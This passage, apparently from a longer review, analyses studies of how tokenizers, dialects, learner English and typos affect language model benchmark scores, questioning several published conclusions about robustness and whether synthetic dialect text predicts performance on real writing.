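| Vocabulary | Same author? | Author change | Register | Learner errors | Dialect | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 79.2 | 62.7 | 51.6 | 14.1 | 85.9 | 58.7 |
| 4,000 | 81.9 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 15.2 | 88.2 | 61.9 |
| 32,000 | 82.7 | 64.9 | 57.9 | 21.7 | 88.8 | 63.2 |
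| 64,000 | 82.8 | 66.3 | 56.4 | 23.6 | 88.8 | 63.6 |
| 128,000 | 82.7 | 67.1 | 54.3 | 22.8 | 88.7 | 63.1 |

(The paper prints 58.7 as the smallest vocabulary's dialect score. That is the same as its mean and must be a misprint, since the mean implies about 85.9.)

The smallest vocabulary came last on all five tasks, even though smaller tokens could make it easier to notice that a word ends in "in" instead of "ing". A larger vocabulary helped most clearly on learner errors, where the score rose from 14.1 to 23.6. Wegmann and colleagues suggest that 32,000 tokens are enough for the common standard forms and that the next 32,000 add variants such as "jumper".

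The 128-token limit could partly explain why the smallest vocabulary did poorly on register. The register texts have up to 250 words, so the default limit would have truncated the long ones with every tokenizer, and earliest with the 500-token vocabulary.

Among the vocabularies learned from a single source, the one from Twitter did best, with a mean of 63.4, compared with 63.0 for biomedical abstracts and 62.8 for Wikipedia. Its lead came mainly from the two authorship tasks. It came last on learner errors, which is odd if its advantage comes from representing unusual spellings well.

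The Llama 3 pre-tokenizer scored 63.4 and GPT-2's scored 63.2. Llama 3's was two points better at detecting a change of author between Reddit paragraphs, perhaps because it allows tokens such as "'all" that combine an apostrophe with letters.

### What happened in a second set of models

Most of these differences are under one point, and each score comes from a single training run. Retraining the same model from different random starting values would have changed its score somewhat. The team used McNemar's test, which can show that two trained models differ, but not whether the difference comes from their tokenizers or from chance variation in training.

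An appendix to the paper offers a partial check. Wegmann and colleagues trained another 12 models on books and web pages instead of the mixed text, while most of the vocabularies still came from the mixture. Some results held up better than others:

| Finding | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens beat 32,000 on typos | By 3.2 points | By 3.6 points |
| Best vocabulary size on GLUE overall | 32,000 | 64,000 |
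| Best vocabulary size on form | 64,000 | 32,000 and 64,000 tied |
| Twitter against Wikipedia on form | Twitter ahead by 0.6 | Wikipedia ahead by 0.7 |
| Llama 3 against GPT-2 boundaries on form | Llama 3 ahead by 0.2 | GPT-2 ahead by 0.8 |

The team attributes the changes to a mismatch between the text used to build the vocabulary and the text used for training, but chance could also produce reversals this small. The starting tokenizer scored 64.9 on author change in the first set and 68.3 in the second, a larger difference than most of those between tokenizers.

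There is therefore fairly strong evidence that models with small vocabularies handle typos better, and that those with the smallest vocabulary do poorly on form. The evidence that robustness and sensitivity need different vocabulary sizes (32,000 and 64,000, respectively) is much weaker.

### Predicting a tokenizer's score

Training a model to test each tokenizer is expensive, so engineers often count the tokens that each tokenizer produces for the same text and prefer the one that produces the fewest. In this study, higher token counts tended to go with lower scores on the robustness tasks, which test meaning (a correlation of −.45), and higher scores on the sensitivity tasks, which test form (.37).

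This pattern may rest on very few cases. If each correlation compares 12 tokenizers, it would have to exceed about .58 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Token counts also fall automatically as a vocabulary grows, so Wegmann and colleagues warn against using them to compare vocabularies of different sizes. Rényi efficiency, which measures how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary, was an even weaker predictor, with correlations of −.20 and −.03.

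The team's own method, a logistic regression classifier they had also used to help screen tasks, did far better. For sentence pairs in GLUE, they gave the classifier every pairing of a token from one sentence with a token from the other. The classifier's scores correlated at .86 with BERT's on both kinds of task.

This method has the advantage of using the labels. A token count is the same whether the task is to find duplicate questions or to identify the author, even though different tokenizers may suit the two tasks. But some of the .86 correlation may come from the tokenizer without boundaries, which did much worse than the others. A method that singled out that tokenizer could have a high correlation and still rank the rest badly.

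### TokSuite: fourteen tokenizers in the same model

Wegmann and colleagues built their own tokenizers. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) compared 14 that developers already use, including those of GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. They trained one model of roughly a billion parameters with each tokenizer, using the same design and training data. The models also had matching starting values, so a token shared by two vocabularies began with the same vector in both models.

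The models were trained on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English and the rest Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. The team tested them on very easy multiple-choice items, such as "The capital of France is", chosen because most of the models got them right. Native speakers wrote altered versions of each item. The results are relative drops, so 0.06 means a model lost 6% of its original score.

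These are the losses on four kinds of English error for some of the tokenizers. ByT5's tokenizer has no learned vocabulary and treats every byte as a token. Tekken is a tokenizer from the French company Mistral.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Misspellings | Typos | Wrong keys | Deleted letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 259 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
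| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Average of all 14 | | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

On misspellings, ByT5 lost the least performance of the 14 models, which fits the finding that small units help. On typos, however, it lost twice as much as Llama 3.2, which contradicts that finding. One of the typos is "doctro" for "doctor", which the Llama tokenizer splits into "do", "ct" and "ro". ByT5 receives the same six letters as in "doctor" with the last two swapped, so one would expect it to lose less.

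A smaller drop in accuracy also doesn't always mean a better score. ByT5 answered 90% of the original English items correctly and Llama 3.2 answered all of them, but after the misspellings, both would be at about 85%.

A spelling change can cause failures even when it doesn't split a word into unfamiliar pieces. When the team changed "The number of days in a week is" to "The number of days in a weak is", six of the 14 models got it wrong. Both "week" and "weak" are ordinary words with tokens of their own, so the models failed because the new token has a different meaning.

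The English comparisons use only about 28 items on average for each kind of change, and their results vary between training runs. The team trained the Llama 3.2 version three times from different starting values, and its loss on English noise, which includes typos and wrong keys, ranged from 0.09 to 0.14. The averages for all 14 tokenizers ranged only from 0.10 to 0.19.

In another check, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on the same text instead of the same number of tokens. On English spelling and grammar, the loss with Gemma 2's tokenizer fell from 0.14 to zero, while the loss with Comma's, another BPE tokenizer, rose from 0.05 to 0.15. They conclude that robustness stayed much the same, which is true of the average over all five languages, but the ranking of tokenizers for English spelling looks unreliable.

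### Larger models and longer training

Altıntaş and colleagues also argue that the tokenizer matters more for robustness than a model's size or training length, but their own English results are evidence against this. With the Llama 3.2 tokenizer, the loss on English spelling fell from 0.14 in a model with 300 million parameters to 0.12 at one billion and 0.05 at seven billion.

Longer training seems to help as well. The companies' own models use the same tokenizers but have trained on far more text:

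| Tokenizer and model | English spelling and grammar | English noise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, in TokSuite | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.2, Meta's 1B model | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2, in TokSuite | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2, Google's 2B model | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The comparison isn't controlled, since the companies' training data also differ. But the loss nearly disappears while the tokenizer stays the same, so the tokenizer doesn't make it unavoidable. A model trained on enough misspellings can apparently learn what the fragments mean.

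Reading bytes does not guarantee robustness either. Bolmo-1B, a newer model that learns how to group bytes, lost 0.23 on English noise, more than any of the 14 TokSuite models.

The choice of tokenizer may matter little for English in general. *Beyond Text Compression* (Lotz, Lopes and colleagues, 2025) compared tokenizers in models of different sizes and found negligible effects on English tasks but consistent differences in multilingual ones. It also found that results from small models can be used to predict which tokenizer differences will matter in larger ones. This supports testing tokenizers on small models, but it does not show that a 13-point drop on typos would be as large in a bigger model.

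*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) adds information about a token's letters to its vector, so that a model does not have to learn from examples how each token is spelled. This improved results on spelling tasks and on standard benchmarks for models of 40 million to 800 million parameters.

Larger models still lose a little performance because of their tokenizers. BPE keeps tokens that were only steps towards a longer one, like "oing" on the way to "doing". These tokens seldom appear in normal text, so a model gets little training on them, but a typo can produce them. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", which can split into "ass" and the rare token "sembly". Removing these tokens reduced the performance loss on text with altered words from 1.78% to 0.82% for Qwen-3-8B, and from 0.98% to 0.29% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

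## How much models lose

On the first dialect benchmark, models lost little. For VALUE, Ziems and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SAE and tested it on the original items, on a copy with AAE grammar, and on a copy with AAE grammar and vocabulary. Each score averages three training runs:

| Task | SAE | AAE grammar | AAE grammar and vocabulary | Full drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 92.4 | 2.2 |
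| QNLI | 92.8 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 1.4 |
| QQP | 90.9 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 1.4 |
| STS-B | 89.4 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 0.9 |
| MNLI | 83.6 | 83.0 | 82.8 | 0.8 |
| RTE | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.8 | −1.4 |

Excluding RTE, which is unreliable, the average drop is 1.3 points, of which grammar alone accounts for 1.0. On MNLI, the dictionary changed more than twice as many items as any single grammar rule but lowered the score by only another 0.2 points. Respellings such as "jus" and "goin" apparently did little harm there.

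RoBERTa's error rate on SST-2 rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The model made few mistakes to begin with, so this two-point rise means an AAE speaker would see about 40% more of them.

### Singapore English and translation

Multi-VALUE produced much larger losses. Ziems and colleagues tested models on conversational questions (CoQA), on turning questions into database queries, and on translation. All the models had learned their tasks without any of the synthetic dialect text:

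| Variety | Questions (RoBERTa) | Database queries (BART-large) | Translation into German (NLLB-1.3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 81.8 | 70.5 | 42.6 |
| Chicano | 81.5 | 68.2 | 40.6 |
| Appalachian | 79.1 | 65.2 | 37.5 |
| Urban AAE | 76.6 | 64.5 | 34.2 |
| Indian | 76.1 | 62.8 | 29.4 |
| Colloquial Singapore | 68.8 | 63.0 | 25.3 |

The query scores measure how often the model's query returned the right result. The translation scores are BLEU scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The published drop of 18.9% for Singapore English questions is again a percentage of the dialect score.

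The database results rule out the mismatch between dialect questions and SAE passages as the explanation for the CoQA losses. A database table has no dialect, yet the losses there were also large. Using a bigger model didn't help much. On Indian English queries, T5-base lost 8.5 points and T5-3B, more than ten times its size, lost 9.1.

The team also read 30 errors for each dialect. Some were easy to understand, such as an answer that changed from "yes" to "no" when a question contained two negatives. More strangely, when the rules removed "did" or "is" from a yes-or-no question, RoBERTa often answered with a noun phrase, as if someone had asked "who" or "what".

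Training on synthetic text that mixed features from all the dialects removed most of the loss on Singapore English. A RoBERTa model trained this way scored 78.5 on it, up from 68.8, but lost 1.2 points on SAE. The same rules produced the training and test text, so this estimate is optimistic.

In translation, the average loss over the five dialects was 22% of the SAE score for German, 19% for Gujarati and Russian, and 13% for Chinese. Ziems and colleagues suggest that dialect lowers scores more when the target language has a structure close to English. Gujarati fits this explanation poorly, since its loss was larger than Chinese's even though it normally puts the verb at the end of the clause, unlike English and Chinese. The larger loss in German may be partly due to the metric, BLEU, which compares the output with a translation of the SAE sentence. A translation that keeps the dialect's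 word order therefore scores lower even if a German reader would understand it.

### Dialects and ESL in Trans-EnV

Lee and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 on Trans-EnV without any further training. These are the average losses in percentage points:

| Tasks | 18 dialects | 20 ESL varieties |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA) | 1.3 | 10.9 |
| Reasoning (GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande) | 4.7 | 22.6 |
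| GSM8K alone | 2.0 | 17.7 |
| HellaSwag alone | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| WinoGrande alone | 10.9 | 39.3 |

Lee and colleagues conclude from these averages that ESL English is harder for models than dialect, and that models lose more on reasoning tasks than on knowledge tasks. The second conclusion depends heavily on WinoGrande. Without it, the average dialect loss on reasoning tasks is 1.3 points, the same as on knowledge tasks. The average ESL loss on reasoning tasks falls to 13.3 points, not far above the 10.9 on knowledge tasks.

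They also report that models with strong reasoning abilities, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, are more robust. For o4-mini, this finding depends on one odd result on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most likely continuation of a text. Without that task, its average dialect loss is 3.7 points, the largest of the six models tested on MMLU.

### Scores below a coin toss

WinoGrande gives the model a sentence with a blank and two possible ways to fill it, so random guessing gets 50% right. On the basic-level (A) ESL versions, the seven models averaged between 38.5% and 47.3%, all below chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 91.1% to 44.6%.

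The scoring method helps to explain how this could happen. The prompt allowed models to guess or answer "none of the above" if no option matched. A program then read the answer from the text after "The answer is", so "none of the above" was marked wrong. Models would presumably give that reply mostly when they could no longer interpret an item.

Excluded items can't be the cause of the low WinoGrande scores at level A. Trans-EnV's vocabulary limit removed a quarter of the items at that level but under 2% at the intermediate level (B), where scores were just as low, from 37.4% to 47.1%.

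The number of edits doesn't explain the scores. Newfoundland English averages 7.6 edits per WinoGrande item, and Qwen-2.5-72B scored 62.8% on it. French level A averages only 1.1, but Qwen scored lower on it, at 46.5%.

Unlike the dialect versions, the ESL versions are all simplified for the learner's level, which begins with replacing difficult words. Suppose a sentence mentions a trophy and a suitcase, and the two options are "trophy" and "suitcase". If the program changes "suitcase" to "bag" in the sentence but not in the options, the model has to work out that the suitcase is the bag. If the program rewrites the sentence around the blank, the blank may disappear. Problems like these seem much more likely to explain the losses than an inability to understand basic English, although only a check of the items would confirm it.

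This affects the study's best-known number, a fall in accuracy of up to 46.3 percentage points, which matches Qwen's drop on WinoGrande at level B, from 83.7% to 37.4%. The number probably measures broken items more than how badly models serve learners.

### Mathematics problems without subjects

On GSM8K, the seven models scored between 91.1% and 96.4% on the original problems and averaged between 71.9% and 76.7% on the level A versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.4 points, almost as much as the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, which lost 21.1.

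The scores depend on the imitated first language in a revealing way:

| First language (level A) | Drops subjects? | Edits per item | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | No | 1.2 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| French | No | 1.2 | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Japanese | No | 3.2 | 80.0 | 74.6 |
| German | No | 2.2 | 79.9 | 74.7 |
| Mandarin | Yes | 2.0 | 75.3 | 70.5 |
| Russian | Yes | 3.5 | 74.7 | 67.9 |
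| Turkish | Yes | 3.3 | 71.0 | 66.4 |
| Spanish | Yes | 3.5 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Portuguese | Yes | 3.3 | 70.4 | 66.0 |
| Arabic | Yes | 3.1 | 70.2 | 64.9 |

For all seven models at both levels, the six languages whose feature list includes leaving out the subject have the six lowest scores. The number of edits predicts the score less well. For example, the Japanese version has more edits than the Mandarin one but a higher score.

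Leaving out a subject can easily remove information that a problem needs. For example, if "She" is dropped from "Ana has 12 eggs and Ben has 5. She sells 3. How many does Ana have left?", the second sentence becomes "Sells 3", and nobody can tell whose eggs were sold. Trans-EnV's meaning checker might well accept the change, since all the keywords and numbers are still there.

If a rewritten problem lacks a subject needed to solve it, the original answer would be no better supported than another, and a stronger model would have little advantage. The similar losses of strong and weak models fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a missing subject could also make a problem harder but still solvable. Having a few dozen people solve the rewritten problems would show how many still have an answer.

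Excluded items hardly matter here either. The team dropped 100 of the 1,319 problems at level A. Even if o4-mini had solved all 100 in SAE, its SAE score on the rest would have been 96.1%, compared with 96.4% on the full set. Exclusions matter more on MMLU, which lost nearly half of its questions at level A, because Lee and colleagues compare the ESL score with the score on the whole original dataset.

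### When the SAE score is wrong

A faulty baseline can distort the measured drop as much as a faulty dialect rewrite can. On HellaSwag, o4-mini scored 79.4% in Standard American English and averaged 86.0% across 18 dialects, scoring higher in every dialect than in Standard American English.

o4-mini scored 79.4% on HellaSwag in SAE and 86.8% on the version in the dialect of south-east England, which leaves 77% of the items unchanged. Dialect can't explain this difference. If the unchanged items were about as hard as the rest and o4-mini still got 79.4% of them right, it would have had to get 112% of the changed ones right. The SAE score must therefore be too low. Lee and colleagues limited replies to 2,048 tokens, so more of o4-mini's replies in the SAE run may have ended before they reached "The answer is".

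That same dialect can serve as a rough control because so little of its text differs from SAE. On MMLU, where 83% of the items are unchanged, DeepSeek-R1-70B's score rose by 1.8 points. On TruthfulQA, where 93% are unchanged, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 1.6. Differences of this size can therefore appear with almost no dialect in the test, and they are larger than the average dialect loss on these knowledge tasks, which is 1.3 points. Averaging over many models and dialects makes that small loss more credible, but a drop of a point or two for one model in one dialect is very weak evidence of a dialect effect.

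### Distance from SAE

Lee and colleagues also found that models lose more accuracy on dialects that are further from SAE, though the strength of this relationship varied between datasets. They measured each dialect's distance from colloquial American English using its 235 eWAVE features.

But the same eWAVE ratings also determine which features Trans-EnV applies, so distant dialects tend to get more edits. Across the 18 dialects, the number of edits per WinoGrande item correlates at about .75 with the drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score. At the extremes, Gemini loses 1.1 points on the English of south-east England, which has 0.3 edits per item, and 22.8 points on Newfoundland English, which has 7.6. More edits add unfamiliar grammar but also create more chances to damage an item, and the correlation can't separate these effects.

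The kind of edit matters too. The Welsh English version has about three edits per item, half as many as the East Anglian version, but Gemini lost 19.3 points on the Welsh version and 14.0 on the East Anglian one.

Lee and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to training data because the dialects with low scores have fewer speakers. The dialect of Tristan da Cunha is a strong counterexample. The island has only a few hundred inhabitants, so hardly any text in its dialect can exist, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.4% on that version of WinoGrande, the same as on Australian English. The simplest explanation is that Trans-EnV makes only about two edits per item for this dialect.

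The equivalent argument for English as a second language (ESL) has a similar problem. The team grouped first languages by how hard American government instructors think they are for English speakers to learn, and found smaller losses for the easier groups. Spanish and Portuguese are in the easiest group and Japanese is in the hardest, but on GSM8K all seven models did much better on the Japanese ESL version than on the Spanish and Portuguese ones. Whether the program drops the subjects of sentences predicts those scores better than the difficulty of the language does.

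### GPT-5.2 on ESL and typos

Liu and colleagues used Trans-EnV's level A text for eight first languages, so that text's faults affect their results. But they also tested the same models with MulTypo's typos, which makes the study unusually useful for distinguishing losses caused by damaged text from losses caused by difficult language.

These are the MMLU scores of three of the four models, with the ESL columns averaged over the eight languages:

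| Model | Clean SAE | 10% typos | 70% typos | ESL | ESL and 70% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 80.8 | 70.4 | 66.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 56.4 | 50.9 |

GPT-5.2 lost less than one point at a typo rate that people might produce. Even at the 70% rate, it lost 4.9 points, less than the 7 to 14 points that the small BERT models in the tokenizer study lost on GLUE-typo.

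On ESL text, GPT-5.2 lost 15.3 points and the much weaker Qwen lost 12.8. The rewriting may have made some questions unanswerable. If 27% were unanswerable and the models picked among the four options at random on those, GPT-5.2 would score 69.3%, DeepSeek 67.8% and Qwen 57.3%, each within about a point of its real score. The models could also have misread a quarter of the questions for some other reason, but it would be odd for the newest and the smallest of the three to do so at nearly the same rate.

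The GSM8K results show the same pattern. At the 70% typo rate, the strongest models lost 5 to 7 points and the weakest 18 to 19, so ability clearly helps a model cope with typos. On ESL text, all four models lost 19 to 22 points, close to the average loss of the seven older models in the Trans-EnV study. It would be surprising if newer models had improved so much on typos but made no progress on learners' English.

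Liu and colleagues conclude that, on tests with fixed answers, typos and ESL together usually lower scores by less than the sum of their separate losses. They put the difference at 10.8 points for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, but their scores don't support this figure. The separate losses of 15.3 and 4.9 points add up to 20.2, only 0.5 points more than the combined loss of 19.7.

Results on open-ended tasks were less consistent. On AlpacaFarm, where GPT-4o compared GPT-5.2's answers with reference answers, GPT-5.2 won 92.2% of comparisons with clean prompts, 91.4% with severe typos and 85.8% with ESL prompts. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a reply follows the prompt's instructions, severe typos lowered scores more than ESL prompts did. GPT-5.2 fell from 78.4% with clean prompts to 64.3% with ESL prompts and 52.9% with severe typos.

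The IFEval result may again be due partly to the test items. If a typo garbles a keyword that the prompt asks the model to include, the model can copy the garbled form and fail a check for the original spelling. Ordinary users sometimes mistype important words too, but they seldom check the answer for the exact spelling they intended.

### EnDive and ReDial

For EnDive, Gupta and colleagues tested five models, each with and without instructions to reason step by step, and concluded that models consistently do worse in dialect. Their results are less uniform than that. DeepSeek-V3 lost about one point on the AAE version of BoolQ and did slightly better in AAE than in SAE on COPA, a test of cause and effect. On other tasks, its scores changed dramatically:

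| Task | SAE, direct | AAE, direct | SAE, step by step | AAE, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 89.5 | 60.9 | 90.3 | 84.1 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 81.7 | 54.8 | 88.4 | 51.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 85.9 | 85.3 | 74.3 | 86.5 |

In mathematics, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 28.7 points to 6.2 for AAE and from 29.1 to 3.2 for Indian English. The model could therefore still solve most of the AAE problems. Memorization of the SAE problems might account for some of the difference. A single figure for the dialect loss would be misleading when the prompt changes it this much.

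On WSC, reasoning raised the SAE score and lowered the AAE one. WSC, like WinoGrande, asks what a pronoun refers to, and scores on it have also dropped sharply under an entirely different rewriting method. Such items depend on a few exact words, and a fluent paraphrase can remove the pronoun or make clear what it refers to. Models may also misunderstand dialect pronouns, but then reasoning should help at least a little.

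The programming result has the opposite problem, an apparent gain of 12 points from writing in AAE. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same gain in Chicano English, and its SAE score of 74.15 nearly matched DeepSeek's 74.17 in the corresponding comparison. Such close agreement between two unrelated models on such a low score is suspicious, and the apparent gains probably come from a faulty SAE baseline.

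ReDial avoids some of these faults because AAE speakers wrote its text. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* summarizes ReDial as finding that models are broadly brittle on reasoning tasks in AAE. Models generally lost more on ReDial than on Multi-VALUE's version of the same problems, so careless automatic rewriting does not explain every large loss.

### Vietnamese dialects and French spelling

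*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* supports a more moderate estimate. People from six regions rewrote 400 items covering emotion recognition, entailment and two kinds of question answering. Ten models lost 2.8 points on average. The largest loss, 6.2 points, was on the dialects from Quang Binh to Hue in central Vietnam. Scores rose slightly on northern dialects, which are closest to the written standard.

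Here the strongest model did have an advantage. GPT-4o lost at most 2.0 points on any dialect, while Qwen2.5-0.5B lost up to 9.2. Reviewers judged that 6.5% of the rewrites had lost their original meaning and another 21.4% had kept only part of it. Few of those changes probably made the answers wrong, since GPT-4o's score fell so little.

The team also measured a small language model's perplexity on each dialect, which is higher for text that the model assigns a lower probability. Average perplexity was 3.3 times that of standard Vietnamese for central dialects from Quang Binh to Hue, and 0.93 times for northern ones. The six regions ranked in almost the same order by performance loss as by perplexity. This is better evidence for the role of training data than the Trans-EnV results, because people wrote the text and its length hardly changed.

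Some users also type standard French without its accents and apostrophes. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this separately from typing errors. One set of items had missing apostrophes ("jai" for "j'ai"), another had missing accents ("ecole" for "école"), and a third had letters replaced by their neighbours on a French keyboard. The higher of two settings changed about 5% of words in the apostrophe set and 10% in the other two.

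The team protected numbers and any word that a question was about. Two language models then screened every item, and people reviewed the doubtful ones and a random sample. With this much care, the losses were small:

| Model | Original | Higher setting | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 72.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.4 | 77.1 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7 | 80.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.4 | 61.1 | 1.3 |
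| Gemma-3-12B | 75.9 | 74.7 | 1.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 78.7 | 78.0 | 0.6 |

Only the losses of the two smaller Qwen models were statistically significant. Within each family, larger models lost less. Keyboard typos caused the largest losses, but they also changed twice as many words as the missing apostrophes did.

Spelling variation can also lower a model's confidence in the right answer without changing its choice, and accuracy doesn't measure this. Yu and colleagues recorded the probability each model gave to every option. In one mathematics question, removing some accents lowered Qwen3-14B's confidence in the right answer, and removing one more accent made it choose a wrong answer. Over the whole benchmark, the quality of these probabilities got worse for all six models, and larger models were not consistently better protected. This matters for a service that uses the probabilities to decide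 which answers are uncertain enough to pass to a person.

### Consistency in the models of late 2026

By November 2026, OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and a test from that month gives some idea of how newer models perform when a question changes form. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the related questions.

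Much of that fall comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time will get four in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors are independent. But an average user asks more than four questions, so the stricter figure is closer to what people experience when they rely on a model.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a news report, describes the exam's related questions as changing the wording, objects or layout. None of these is a change of dialect or spelling, and a new object or layout can itself make a question harder. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra's leading score of 92.4% is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle the same question in Singapore English or with two letters swapped.

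## Whether results on synthetic text hold for real writing

A score on rewritten text may not predict how a model will handle a real person's messages, because the rewriting rules overuse dialect grammar, draw it largely from descriptions of speech, and ignore the setting. Multi-VALUE also leaves out vocabulary and most informal spelling. Ziems and colleagues, who created it, add that eWAVE covers only the variation that linguists encountered often enough to record.

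In *TADA*, a paper on adapting models to dialects, Held, Ziems and Yang (2023) warn that natural dialect often brings a change of topic and register. Rewriting an American question in Indian English keeps the original topic, so it won't produce the questions that speakers of Indian English might ask about ration cards, for example.

Some of these differences should make real writing easier for a model than synthetic text, and others harder. The only way to find out which matter more is to test models on both.

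### Gold and synthetic scores

For Multi-VALUE, Ziems and colleagues tested the same models on rule-written CoQA questions and on the gold sets that speakers had corrected. These are the scores of models trained only on SAE:

| Model | SAE | Synthetic Indian | Gold Indian | Synthetic Chicano | Gold Chicano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.2 | 70.8 | 72.3 | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| RoBERTa | 81.8 | 76.1 | 77.7 | 81.5 | 81.6 |

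For Indian English, the synthetic questions overstate the drop. RoBERTa lost 5.7 points on them and 4.1 on the gold questions, and BERT lost 6.4 and 4.9. The researchers say this may be because the rules use dialect features more densely than some of the annotators do. For Chicano English, the synthetic and gold scores are close, but most of the questions are in SAE in both versions, so the scores could not have differed much.

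The gap between the synthetic and gold results for Indian English may arise because the gold set contains less dialect. The rules changed 6,825 of the 7,983 questions, but only 5,289 were still in dialect after the annotators had finished. If the other 1,536 went back to SAE, dividing each drop by the share of questions in dialect gives 6.7 points for RoBERTa on the synthetic set and 6.2 on the gold set, and 7.5 and 7.4 for BERT. Rule-written questions would then be about as hard as corrected ones. If the team deleted the 1,536 questions instead, the gold figures are 5.0 for RoBERTa and 6.0 for BERT, and a real difference remains.

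VALUE's results for AAE go the other way. These are the scores of RoBERTa trained on SAE:

| Task | SAE | Synthetic AAE | Gold AAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| QNLI | 92.8 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| QQP | 90.9 | 89.5 | 89.2 |
| RTE | 66.4 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| STS-B | 89.4 | 88.5 | 88.2 |

The gold score is lower than the synthetic score in all six tasks, but by only 0.35 points on average. The difference is probably larger for speakers' own writing, because most gold items are synthetic sentences that speakers approved unchanged. In MNLI, speakers translated 21% of the gold items themselves. If RoBERTa scored 82.8 on the rest, as it did on the synthetic set, it must have scored about 79.5 on the speakers' translations. That is a drop of four points from SAE, compared with 0.8 on the synthetic set.

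That estimate is rough because speakers translated the items on which the rules had done badly, and those may have been harder to begin with. Ziems and colleagues give no SAE score for the gold items alone, which would have shown whether they were.

### The claim of a lower bound

Ziems and colleagues conclude from the Indian English results that synthetic scores are a lower bound on performance for a dialect, meaning that a model should do at least as well with real speakers as it does on text generated by the rules. If this were true, a developer could run the cheap synthetic test to learn the lowest performance to expect with real speakers.

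The CoQA gold sets can't establish whether results on synthetic text hold for real writing, because the annotators corrected rule-written questions instead of writing their own from scratch, with their own vocabulary and spelling. Removing a faulty edit moves a question back towards SAE, so a model's score on a corrected set will usually fall between its scores on the synthetic version and the original.

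The bound fails where speakers wrote more of the text, slightly in VALUE and more clearly in ReDial. In ReDial, the speakers' versions generally lowered scores more than the rules did, perhaps partly because the speakers reworded the instructions. The bound is therefore a weak guarantee, since it holds only if people change nothing except their grammar.

### Word games in Indian English

Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi (2024), in *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding*, compared synthetic Indian English with real Indian English. The conversations they used come from *MD3* (2023), a collection of 20 hours of recordings from India, Nigeria and the United States. In one of the recorded games, a player describes a word without using certain related words, and a partner guesses it.

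The team kept the conversations in which the partner guessed correctly, hid the answer, and asked language models for it. The models either guessed freely or picked from a list of all the answers in the collection. Besides the real American and Indian conversations, the team made an American set rewritten by Multi-VALUE's Indian English rules and an Indian set from which GPT-4 had removed the dialect. These are the percentages of correct answers before any extra training:

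| Conversations | GPT-4, free | GPT-4, list | GPT-3.5, free | GPT-3.5, list | Llama 3 70B, free | Llama 3 70B, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 67.8 | 78.8 | 52.7 | 50.8 | 60.5 | 67.5 |
| American, rewritten by rule | 60.0 | 74.4 | 40.0 | 31.6 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| Indian | 45.6 | 72.5 | 34.4 | 47.5 | 43.8 | 56.9 |
| Indian, dialect removed | 45.8 | 77.1 | 39.7 | 57.3 | 45.8 | 60.3 |

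In five of the six comparisons, the models did worse on real Indian English than on the synthetic version. GPT-4's score fell by 8 points on the rule-generated text and by 22 on text from real speakers. Taken at face value, these results contradict the claim that scores on synthetic text are a lower bound for scores on real writing.

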